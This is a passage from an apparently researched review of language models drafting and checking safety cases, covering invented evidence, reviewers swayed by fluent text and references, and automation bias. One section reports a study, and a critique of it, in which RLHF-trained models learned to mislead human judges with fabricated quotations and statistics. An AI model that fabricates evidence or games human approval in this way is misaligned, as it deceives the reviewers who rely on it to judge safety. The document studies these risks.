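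There is some evidence that reviewers disagree about machine-written material. Several researchers have asked models to produce defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reports low agreement between two safety experts who reviewed the defeaters from a 2024 study. In the Apollo study, the two reviewers of the human-written case also agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44 between their ratings. When qualified reviewers disagree about the same text, a single error rate depends heavily on who did the rating.

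Siddique concludes from problems like these that safety analysis is poorly suited to the kind of benchmark that has driven progress in programming, where a test either passes or fails. This is convincing for questions that require professional judgment, such as whether a hazard list is complete or a severity rating is right. It is less convincing for evidence, because checking whether HF-021 exists, or which software version the engineers tested in TR-097, doesn't require that judgment. Researchers with access to the files could count such faults with little disagreement.

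### NASA's survey of the early research

In May 2025, Graydon and Lehman presented a survey of research on using language models to write or assess assurance arguments. They had noticed growing enthusiasm in aviation, including a roadmap in which the Federal Aviation Administration expected AI to generate certification documents automatically, and wanted to know whether any scientific evidence supported that enthusiasm.

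They found 14 works: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Seven proposed using models to generate arguments or parts of them, six to generate defeaters, and four to translate parts of an argument into a formal language for other kinds of analysis. Twelve of the 14 cited better results than fallible humans achieve as a hoped-for benefit, and six cited saving money. Only eight described a study of whether the idea worked.

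Four works gave the model a quiz. One asked 13 questions about the notation, such as whether a parent element can have several children, and set six small writing tasks, such as producing a goal with two sub-goals. The answers are in online manuals, and Graydon and Lehman also object that such a quiz confuses a representation with the thing it represents. Drawing a goal with two sub-goals does not show that a model can work out why a system is safe.

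Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce part of an argument, or a set of defeaters (reasons to doubt an argument), that people had written. One group gave a model 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and asked for defeaters. Human assessors marked whether each result matched the existing defeaters completely, partially or not at all. The model completely identified more than half of the existing defeaters.

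Graydon and Lehman's objections about memorised answers and small academic examples apply to tests of this kind, even though the results sound encouraging. They add that a published example is not necessarily a good one to copy. Some researchers marked a model down for producing the wrong number of defeaters, although nobody knows what the right number is.

The remaining studies compared several models or prompts to find which came closest to a human-written example. Such comparisons can help tool developers choose among the options, but they cannot show that the closest match is good enough. They also have all the problems of using the human example as the standard.

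The Apollo study avoids some of these objections but not all. The researchers wrote the reference case themselves, so GPT-4o had probably not seen it in training, and they studied a commercial self-driving system rather than a toy example. But they supplied much of the case's content in the prompt, so the model could copy from there instead. The study also treats similarity to a human example as success, an assumption that Graydon and Lehman question more strongly than any other.

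They ask what defeaters add to the work that safety engineers already do. Some published examples, such as a power failure, are ordinary failure conditions that a system safety analysis should have found. A model that repeats them adds little. If a company uses the model in place of the analysis, somebody has to show that it finds failures at least as well. They also question the usual comparison with an unaided person, because a printed checklist of common defeaters might give an engineer much of the same help.

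They argue that the hard part of writing a safety argument is the thinking, which cannot be automated, and that automating some of the typing may save too little to justify the risk. They have not measured this, nor have they tested their suggestion that the tools might make systems less safe. Stronger models have weakened the assumption that only people can do the hard thinking, but engineers would still have to understand the result before they could take responsibility for it.

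The survey ends with 14 unanswered questions. Several directly concern unsupported arguments, such as how good the cited evidence is, whether the people involved will notice evidence against a claim, and whether they will look for more evidence when they need it. In May 2025, the survey concluded that no study had demonstrated that the tools work, and that there was no evidence of an ability that would carry over to full safety arguments in any field. Researchers had not yet run a fair test, so these findings do not show that the tools fail.

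### What has changed since

Language models have improved a great deal, but the studies of safety cases have changed more slowly. Gangopadhyay and colleagues, who last updated their search in May 2026, reviewed 14 papers on assurance cases and defeaters. Nine relied mainly on prompting, three only discussed the idea, and only two gave the model a way to look things up in stored documents.

They share NASA's concerns about small examples and overlap with the training data. They also object to BLEU, one of the measures in the Apollo study, because shared wording doesn't show whether an analysis is correct or traceable. They propose to test models on medical devices whose documents are not public, or on newly built examples, and to have experts prepare a reference analysis. They would measure the number of unsupported claims, among other things, but have no results yet.

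The strongest newer result comes from security. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri and a larger team worked with Catalink, a small company in Cyprus whose wildfire monitoring system uses sensors and a camera to detect fire or smoke and alert firefighters. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Catalink must assess for itself whether the product meets the security requirements, and keep documents that show this. The relevant facts were scattered across design documents, test reports and internal records.

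The team gave an agent access to these private files. For each case, the agent started with one legal requirement and a short description of the product. It searched the documents, refined each search using what it had found, and stopped when it judged that it had enough information. It then wrote an argument as a tree of claims, reasoning steps and evidence. The team instructed it to base each item on evidence and state any gaps explicitly, so it could leave an item blank instead of guessing.

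The agent wrote 70 assurance cases covering seven requirements. Of the 356 items of evidence in them, 307 (86.2%) cited a source and 49 (13.8%) did not. The team calls the share that cited a source "citation coverage" and states that it reflects traceability, not whether the evidence is correct or the argument valid.

Several of NASA's objections do not apply here, because the product is real, the files were private, and the measure does not depend on similarity to a human-written case. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. The team kept everything on local computers so that confidential documents would not go to an outside service. Many manufacturers would share this concern, so the set-up is realistic, but the result does not show what the strongest models of late 2026 would do with the same files.

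The 13.8% is the share of items without a linked source, not the share that the agent invented. The paper treats the unlinked items as signs of gaps in the company's documentation. That may be right, but the agent could also have missed a document that exists, found it without recording where, or made the item up. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the total of 49 doesn't show which ones apply.

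The 307 items with a reference are not necessarily sound either. All four circles in the pump diagram name a report, so counting references would give the diagram 100%, but only the flow accuracy test supports its claim. The references in the Catalink study came from 42 distinct source entries, each used about seven times on average. One design document may be relevant to many claims, but such heavy reuse makes it more important to check whether the document supports each of them. Only 22 of the 42 entries had a normal file extension, which the authors attribute to inconsistent record-keeping. A reviewer might have trouble working out which document some of the others refer to.

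Siddique argues that safety engineers also rely on knowledge that companies have never fully written down: experience of how systems fail, a sense of the setting in which people will use them, and judgment formed by comparing predictions with what happened later. On this view, retrieving more documents does not supply that knowledge. Siddique does not test the claim and calls it an open question whether AI systems could come close. If the claim is right, access to files should reduce invented evidence more than it reduces missed hazards.

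None of these studies gives a rate of invented evidence in real safety cases. The Apollo and pattern-filling studies measured likeness and reasonability, the hazard studies rated the usefulness or validity of what the model wrote, and the Catalink study counted references in security cases. The Catalink figure of 13.8% is the closest, but the share of unsupported evidence in those 70 cases could be lower, because some of the 49 items without a source may be true, or higher, because some of the 307 with a source may cite a document that does not support them.

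## Do reviewers accept arguments because they are well presented?

An irrelevant test report or an invented study does no harm until a reviewer accepts it. One reason for accepting it might be that the document looks good, with fluent sentences, an orderly layout and a reference beside every claim. A reader can notice all of this without knowing anything about the pump. Presentation could sway even a reviewer who believed that an engineer had written every word, so this weakness is separate from deference to machines. Researchers have measured the effects of presentation with trivia questions, web searches and scientific queries, but hardly at all with safety cases.

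### When polish was evidence of effort

Reviewers could once reasonably judge a technical document partly by its polish. Clear, precise prose took time and some grasp of the subject, so a team that had done careless work was less likely to produce it. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) call precise writing "a (very imperfect) proxy" for the care behind a piece of research. They asked whether this proxy still worked once language models could do the writing.

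The researchers collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for formal review, from January 2018 to June 2024. Software estimated from the wording of each abstract whether a language model had helped to write it. A readability formula scored complexity based on sentence length and syllables per word. As a rough measure of quality, the researchers noted which preprints posted since 2023 had later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex papers had better chances of publication if they showed no sign of machine help, but worse chances if they were machine-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

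Complexity is only one part of polish, the detection software makes mistakes, and the data end before the current generation of models. The result is still partly encouraging. The study measured quality by peer reviewers' decisions, so the reversal means that long words and sentences alone did not persuade reviewers, who tended to mark down the more elaborate machine-assisted papers.

Employers also seem to have adjusted. In April 2023 the online job marketplace Freelancer.com gave some of its members a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs before and after the launch. Employers could not see who had used the tool. Before the launch, applicants whose letters closely matched the job description were more likely to hear back. Afterwards, this correlation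 fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so applicants who tailored their own letters benefited less from doing so.

The drop was larger among experienced employers, who may have known the applicants well enough to notice the change. Employers also gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with a reply rose by 22%.

Safety reviewers will probably learn more slowly than employers. An employer on Freelancer.com sees about 50 applications per job and soon finds out whether the person hired can do the work. A safety reviewer reads far fewer documents and may not learn that one was bad until an accident years later. Reputation, which employers use as a substitute, is also less useful to safety reviewers. A manufacturer's reputation is some evidence of its usual standards, but not of whether anyone tested the alarm on a particular version of a product.

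### Length and confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on length. In it, 179 adults in the United States read a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came in nine styles, which combined three lengths with three levels of confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure"). Long explanations from GPT-3.5, one of the three models, had a median of 115 words, and short ones had a median of 34. The briefest responses gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words.

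Readers had more confidence in the long explanations than in the short ones, and more in the short ones than in the bare answers. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with AUC, the probability that a reader was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare answers, and the statistical analysis favoured the view that there was no real difference. The explanations presumably didn't help because a model can explain a wrong answer about as fluently as a right one.

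The opening phrase also had a strong effect, which could be useful. In a companion experiment with ordinary explanations, readers' AUC was about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 or higher, so those probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that their prose did not convey. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and readers were better at judging the answers in those cases. A safety case can give reviewers the same kind of signal if its author writes "we have no study of home use" or leaves the hollow diamond under a claim.

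These participants were not engineers. On the multiple-choice questions they scored about the same as the model whose answers they were reading, which suggests that they knew too little to check it. The researchers also told those with trivia questions not to look anything up. A safety reviewer has training and can ask for documents. But training is of limited help with a citation such as TR-097, the alarm test that engineers ran on the wrong software version, because even an expert on infusion pumps may not know which version was tested.

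*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions in two decision tasks and found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. This is compatible with the result on length, since readers can become more confident overall while remaining just as poor at spotting errors.

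An older experiment suggests that source material can also make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who judged factual claims without help had low confidence, while those with help were overconfident when wrong, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retrieved passages left people more confident than a model's explanation did, whether their judgement was right or wrong. A reviewer with a genuine report open may feel that the checking is done before working out whether the report supports the claim.

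### References that few readers open

A safety case relies mainly on its references to show that it is more than an opinion. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no references, some saw one and some saw five. Of those who saw references, some got search results relevant to the answer and the rest got links left over from other people's questions.

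Participants trusted answers with references more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five references no more than answers with one. They checked the references for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, even by a loose standard. The researchers counted it as a check when someone moved the mouse over the reference number, which revealed the web address, whether or not they opened the page.

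According to the abstract, trust also rose when the references were random, but the detailed results are weaker than this. Participants trusted answers with random references significantly less than answers with relevant ones. The direct comparison with answers that had no references included only the random references that participants had checked. The average ratings were 7.55 with random references and 7.73 with none, which is not a significant difference. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that references increase trust before readers check them, but bad references lose this advantage once checked.

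Votes from a public website support the same conclusion on a larger scale. Visitors typed in a query, read answers from two anonymous AI search systems and chose the answer they preferred. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 of these votes and found that longer answers and answers with more references tended to win. For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model check whether each cited web page supported the sentence that cited it. Irrelevant references were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285, where zero would mean no association).

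This is a correlation, and people may have preferred the answers full of irrelevant references for other reasons. Choosing the better of two answers is also a much less serious decision than approving a medical device. But the result fits with Ding and colleagues' finding that few people check the references.

Researchers who judge answers about scientific literature seem harder to impress. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar voting site for scientific questions, where users clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed references. Longer answers had less than half the advantage they had in *Search Arena*. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons judged by 102 researchers, allowing for differences in length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more references than its rival was 3.5 percentage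 points less likely to win. An answer whose references came from a wider variety of sources, by the same measure, was 1.8 points more likely to win. Both effects are small, but the first is evidence against the idea that more references always impress people.

Voters on another scientific platform showed less restraint. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that the number of references had an "almost decisive effect" on votes in a literature review task, and that answers with fewer but thoughtfully selected references often lost to answers with more.

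The judges in Hou and colleagues' data had two advantages over the public, in that they were researchers and could open the sources. The data do not show which mattered more. Safety reviewers share the first advantage, but whether they can open the sources depends on what the manufacturer hands over and how much time the reviewers have. If eight of a safety case's 400 references were wrong, a reviewer who opened 40 at random would have a 43% chance of missing all eight.

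Hou and colleagues also studied a smaller set of 169 comparisons, in which the judges penalised answers whose reference numbers did not match the reference list. Such mismatches are worth noticing, but they are faults of presentation. HF-021, the invented study of home use, would pass this check if the author used the same code in the diagram and the reference list.

### Text that has learned to win approval

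In these experiments, length and references were by-products of how the models wrote. Training could make the problem worse by teaching a model which features people reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically train a scoring program to predict human approval, then train the language model to score highly. If people approve of persuasive errors, the model may learn to make its errors more persuasive.

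Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models of that period. In one task, the models answered a question about a long passage and argued for their answer. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired for the study, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. Training the models with one scoring program raised the share of wrong answers that readers accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%, and training with another raised it from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a second task, ten students judged computer programs written by the models, with ten minutes for each program and the option to run tests. They accepted 29.6% of the faulty programs before the models were trained and 47.9% afterwards. Training barely improved the models' accuracy on either task.

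One of their examples closely resembles an unsupported safety argument. Asked about the economics of free access to research papers, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of national spending figures. A reader agreed because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model had also invented evidence before this training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, which made it easier to reject.

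Later work casts serious doubt on how far these numbers apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages short during training. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to settle the question. The scoring program was not given the passage at all. As a result, the language model could not learn to answer correctly, and the scoring program could not check its answers. When they reran the original set-up, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

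Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model that could read the whole passage. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and higher scores no longer came with lower accuracy. They did not repeat the part with human readers or retest the other two set-ups. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they think the original effects were greatly inflated.

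The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what normal RLHF does. But the readers did make mistakes, and the faulty set-up is uncomfortably similar to one where a model drafts a safety case without the company's files and a grader judges it without opening them.

### What specialists report about safety cases

The evidence from safety cases themselves is mostly professional experience. Tim Kelly, whose four-stage review method the GSN standard uses, warned in 2007 about cases in which the argument is hard to find. Yu and colleagues report that he called reviewing such a case "industrial archaeology", because the reviewer has to dig the claims and evidence out of the document. This can lead to superficial review rounds that deal mostly with presentation and neglect the argument's structure and content.

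Kelly was worried about badly presented safety cases. Fluent writing should help with that problem, because reviewers can spend less time searching for the argument and more time on the evidence. But a reviewer used to looking for presentation faults will find few in a machine-written case, and may wrongly take that as a sign that the case is good.

Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop the Assurance 2.0 method, admits to a similar reaction in the slides for a talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (2025). Bloomfield asks, "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?" The slides give no answer or data, and don't explain what made the report worse. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that even very experienced people can prefer the wrong document. Bloomfield also calls AI "articulate and persuasive, beguiling", and asks whether inspectors have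 enough time to do a credible job.

A neater argument may also have lost some of its content. In a trial that Bloomfield describes, Google's Gemini Pro converted 285 real claims into a compact logical form, and 36 of them (13%) lost or changed their meaning. In one, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities", so a reviewer who saw only the short version would not know which complexities the author had promised to deal with. The 13% is an error rate for translation into logic, not for ordinary redrafting.

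It is less clear whether reviewers accept a weak argument more readily as a diagram than as prose. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, describes an experiment on whether notation influences the structure of a safety argument, which concerns how people write arguments rather than how they judge them. In security, *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* reports that people did better with tables than with diagrams on simple comprehension tasks, and in some cases on complex ones. This is a reason to doubt that a diagram is always the clearest format, but it doesn't show which format makes reviewers more likely to accept a weak argument. A reviewer can understand every box in the pump diagram and still believe that HF-021 exists. A direct test would give reviewers the same flawed argument as a diagram, a table or plain prose, and count how many in each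 group rejected it.

### Invented references in courts and governments

The best-documented failures outside the laboratory come from the law. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of UK cases that involve false citations, which reached 100 entries in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). In February 2025 he knew of only two or three, and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

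The total includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones, and an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. Lee also counts research entries, which are not always separate judgments. Lee provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, 18% as involving lawyers or law firms, and 18% as mixed or unclear.

The 18 entries for lawyers are the most relevant to professional review. Lawyers have a duty to the court and can look up a case before citing it, so a false citation in a lawyer's filing usually means that someone checked it and missed the error, or that no one checked it. The list doesn't show which happened or whether good presentation was the reason, although a busy reader has little reason to suspect an invented case with a plausible name and a correctly formatted citation.

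Governments have had the same problem. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five incidents in which AI-generated text or citations appeared in official or quasi-official documents. Such documents normally have more than one reader before publication, so the incidents suggest that an institution's own checks can fail. They cannot show how often this happens, because a journalist selected the five examples.

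Neither collection gives a miss rate, because both include only the invented references that someone noticed. The total can rise because more people use AI and more false references are being written. It can also rise without any increase in false references, because judges have become more alert or because someone is now keeping a list.

They are also easier to catch in court, because the other side has a reason to look for mistakes and many judgments are in searchable public databases. A safety case usually has no opponent, and a reviewer who wants to see HF-021 has to ask the manufacturer for it.

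## How strong is automation bias, and does it affect slow document review?

Automation bias, unlike the effects of good presentation, arises only when the reviewer knows that a machine wrote the safety case or is helping to check it. Psychologists have studied this bias since the 1990s, mainly in students, pilots and doctors doing tasks that take seconds or minutes. A safety review can take months, and there is little direct evidence on how AI affects people doing such slow work.

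### Omission errors and commission errors

An omission error means missing a problem because an automated tool did not flag it. Suppose a reviewer of the home infusion pump runs its safety case through an AI tool that looks for faults. The tool returns four comments on the wording but does not flag that free flow is missing from the hazard list. The reviewer takes the lack of a warning as a sign that the list is complete.

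A commission error means following the machine when it is wrong. For example, a reviewer might read in an AI summary that TR-097, the blockage alarm report, shows the alarm sounds in time. The report's cover lists software version 3.8, and the reviewer knows the pump runs version 4.2 but approves the claim because of the summary.

In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) of the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank, expects both errors when regulators use AI to review nuclear plant safety. Stein also warns that people search less widely once a machine has framed the likely problem. A reviewer who starts from a summary about flow rates, blocked lines and programming errors may spend the whole review on those three hazards.

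### Why people stop checking a reliable machine

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained their results in terms of attention. People become complacent about a machine when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Watching a machine that is nearly always right seldom reveals an error, so people shift their attention to work that seems to need it more.

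Suppose an AI tool summarises test reports and 95% of its summaries are correct. A reviewer who compares ten of them with the reports has about a 60% chance of finding no errors. If 99% are correct, the chance is about 90%. A busy reviewer then has a fairly good reason to stop checking, but will no longer discover mistakes after that, so the tool seems perfect. Stein warns that a 95% accurate tool may do the most damage once its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

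Reviewers need not be lazy or gullible for this explanation to hold. Alberdi (2009) similarly argues to safety engineers that "over-reliance" can be the wrong word for why people make these errors. Managers who see the problem as over-reliance tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of the causes.

### Simulated flights

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran some of the founding experiments with Kathleen Mosier and others. *Automation*, her final report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students flew a simulated flight. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges for events that required a button press. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced the events and gave instructions. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right and that the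 aid might not be. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

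Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. They thought the aid was less reliable than it was, estimating on average that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Knowing that a machine makes mistakes is therefore not enough to make people check it.

The aid still improved the total score. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) appears to cover the same experiment. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick state in its abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but in the NASA report this is true only of the events that the aid got wrong.

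In the table, the aid raised the rate of correct responses by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the aid would reduce the overall number of correct responses once it was wrong about more than one event in five. But this calculation counts every error equally, which makes less sense for a safety case, where one missed hazard may matter more than dozens of correct minor checks.

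In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second member of each pair, who also had multiplication problems to solve, made no significant difference to either kind of error. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. On the attention account, this may be because a warning can make someone look twice at an instruction on the screen, but nothing on the screen draws attention to an event that the machine missed. A hazard missing from a safety case may be hard to notice for the same reason.

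People could make commission errors because they never look at the other evidence, or because they look at it and trust the machine more. To find out which, Skitka gave 200 students written scenarios about a plane, a car or a nuclear reactor. Each scenario showed the computer's advice and the conflicting gauge readings together, and stated how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the three scenarios averaged 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people follow bad instructions mainly because they do not check the other evidence. A reviewer who saw "tested on version 3.8" printed beside "the pump runs version 4.2" would therefore probably object.

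In the car and reactor scenarios, students also leaned towards whichever source recommended action, such as shutting down the reactor. The wrong instructions in the flight simulation also called for action, so this preference may explain some of the commission errors. Accepting an AI summary that approves a test report requires no action, so the average of 3.92 errors out of six could be a poor guide to how often reviewers would accept such a summary.

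Trained pilots make these errors too. According to Stein, some pilots shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not. Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported in *Automation Bias* (1998) that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" expected warning signs that had not been there. This is a reason to be cautious about written justifications, since a reviewer might sincerely record seeing evidence that does not exist.

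### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has the largest body of controlled research on this bias. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that 231 clinicians saw only an AI's predictions and 226 also saw explanations of them. Some predictions came from systematically biased models.

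Accurate predictions raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points above the baseline, or by 4.4 points with explanations. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations, though Stein notes that the difference between these two losses was not statistically significant. Based on the figures without explanations, AI advice would reduce average accuracy if more than about a fifth of the predictions came from the biased models. The break-even point in the flight simulation was almost the same.

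The weak effect of explanations is a bad sign for safety cases, because a safety argument is itself an explanation of why a conclusion is true. But a safety case is much longer than an explanation of one diagnosis, and its reviewer can ask the author for more evidence.

Clinicians can also abandon a correct judgment after seeing the machine's advice. Stein cites controlled studies of older decision-support systems in which clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases.

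More recent experiments have used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

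The doctors with faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the faulty-advice group and 90.5% in the error-free group. The loss on the three faulty cases was probably larger than these averages suggest, because the advice on the other three contained no planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

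The trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show how much of the difference was harm from bad advice and how much was benefit from good advice. It does show that 20 hours of training did not make the doctors immune to errors in the AI's output.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation from October 2026, gave trainee radiologists estimates of breast cancer risk from GPT-4 Turbo that were correct in one version and deliberately wrong in the other. The trainees chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of 150 assessments with correct estimates and 67.3% of 150 with wrong ones. Diagnostic accuracy fell significantly among trainees early in their residency but held steady among advanced ones.

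Both experiments used old models, but this matters less than it would in a test of AI accuracy, because the researchers planted the errors and measured how people responded to bad advice. Today's stronger models give bad advice less often, so people have fewer errors to catch but, if the attention account is right, also check less.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent prose worsens automation bias more than a flashing alert does, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

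### Expertise, useful advice and distrust

The same review describes how experience affected the results of a study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

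Expertise clearly helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) describes a review of 45 studies with less consistent results. Experienced clinicians seemed to benefit less from AI support than others did, but not in every study.

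Safety reviewers are usually experienced, so the figures for senior radiologists are the better comparison. But a radiologist has the mammogram on the screen, while a safety reviewer may have to request a document and read 80 pages to check one sentence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. This could reduce the benefit of expertise.

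Good advice also has large benefits. Stein cites a randomised trial in which help from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy on a chest pain case from 47% to 65% for one patient group and from 63% to 80% for another. Experienced people can benefit too. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) reports that emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung when they used AI. A regulator that banned AI from safety reviews to avoid automation bias might lose similar improvements.

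Some people also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested doctors on written cases with and without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 doctors was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it made little use of advice that was better than their own judgment.

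The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. This might partly explain why senior radiologists were better at resisting the wrong suggestions, though a habit of overriding algorithms would also lead them to reject some good advice.

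Reviewers who rarely agree with the machine are therefore not necessarily reviewing carefully. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that common measures such as trust and reliance often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians. For safety cases, the useful measure is whether reviewers accept sound claims and reject unsound ones.

Automation bias may also be weaker in everyday work than in experiments with planted errors. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classification program could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence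 against wholesale copying, but the analysis didn't test how doctors responded to known errors, so it doesn't show that they would have caught a serious mistake.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. This is a weakness for predicting what happens in a clinic, but less of a problem for safety review, which also consists largely of reading documents.

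### Reviews that last for months

Stein addresses slow document review directly but draws largely on other fields. Regulators have made little large-scale use of AI in nuclear reviews, so Stein looks for likely failures before they become routine. A single technical review can take months, and a licensing decision years. Stein identifies three features of this process that protect against automation bias and four risks that come with it.

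Stein concludes that time protects reviewers only if they use it to reason independently. People under pressure tend to rely on quick judgments, so more time should help, but the experiments Stein cites on time pressure are about risky choices, not machine advice, and their results are mixed. The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues followed biased predictions even without the usual time pressure of a hospital.

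Several layers of review also give an organisation more chances to catch faults. Suppose three reviewers each catch half of the faults in a safety case. If they work independently, one fault in eight will get past all three. If they all rely on the same AI summary, they may overlook the same faults, and up to half could get through.

Written reasons can protect a review because they make people engage with the evidence and they give others a record to challenge. They don't provide this protection if the reviewer copies them from the AI's output. The record would then look complete even though nobody had independently examined the evidence.

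Stein's main concern about long reviews is habituation. Over months or years of good results, reviewers may come to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. The attention account makes this plausible, but the evidence comes from much shorter periods. The students in the first flight experiment spent a little over an hour on the task, and the doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes. Reviewers who used a tool for two years might become careless, or they might learn which mistakes to look for. They could learn this only if somebody told them about the mistakes, and feedback on safety decisions is often slow.

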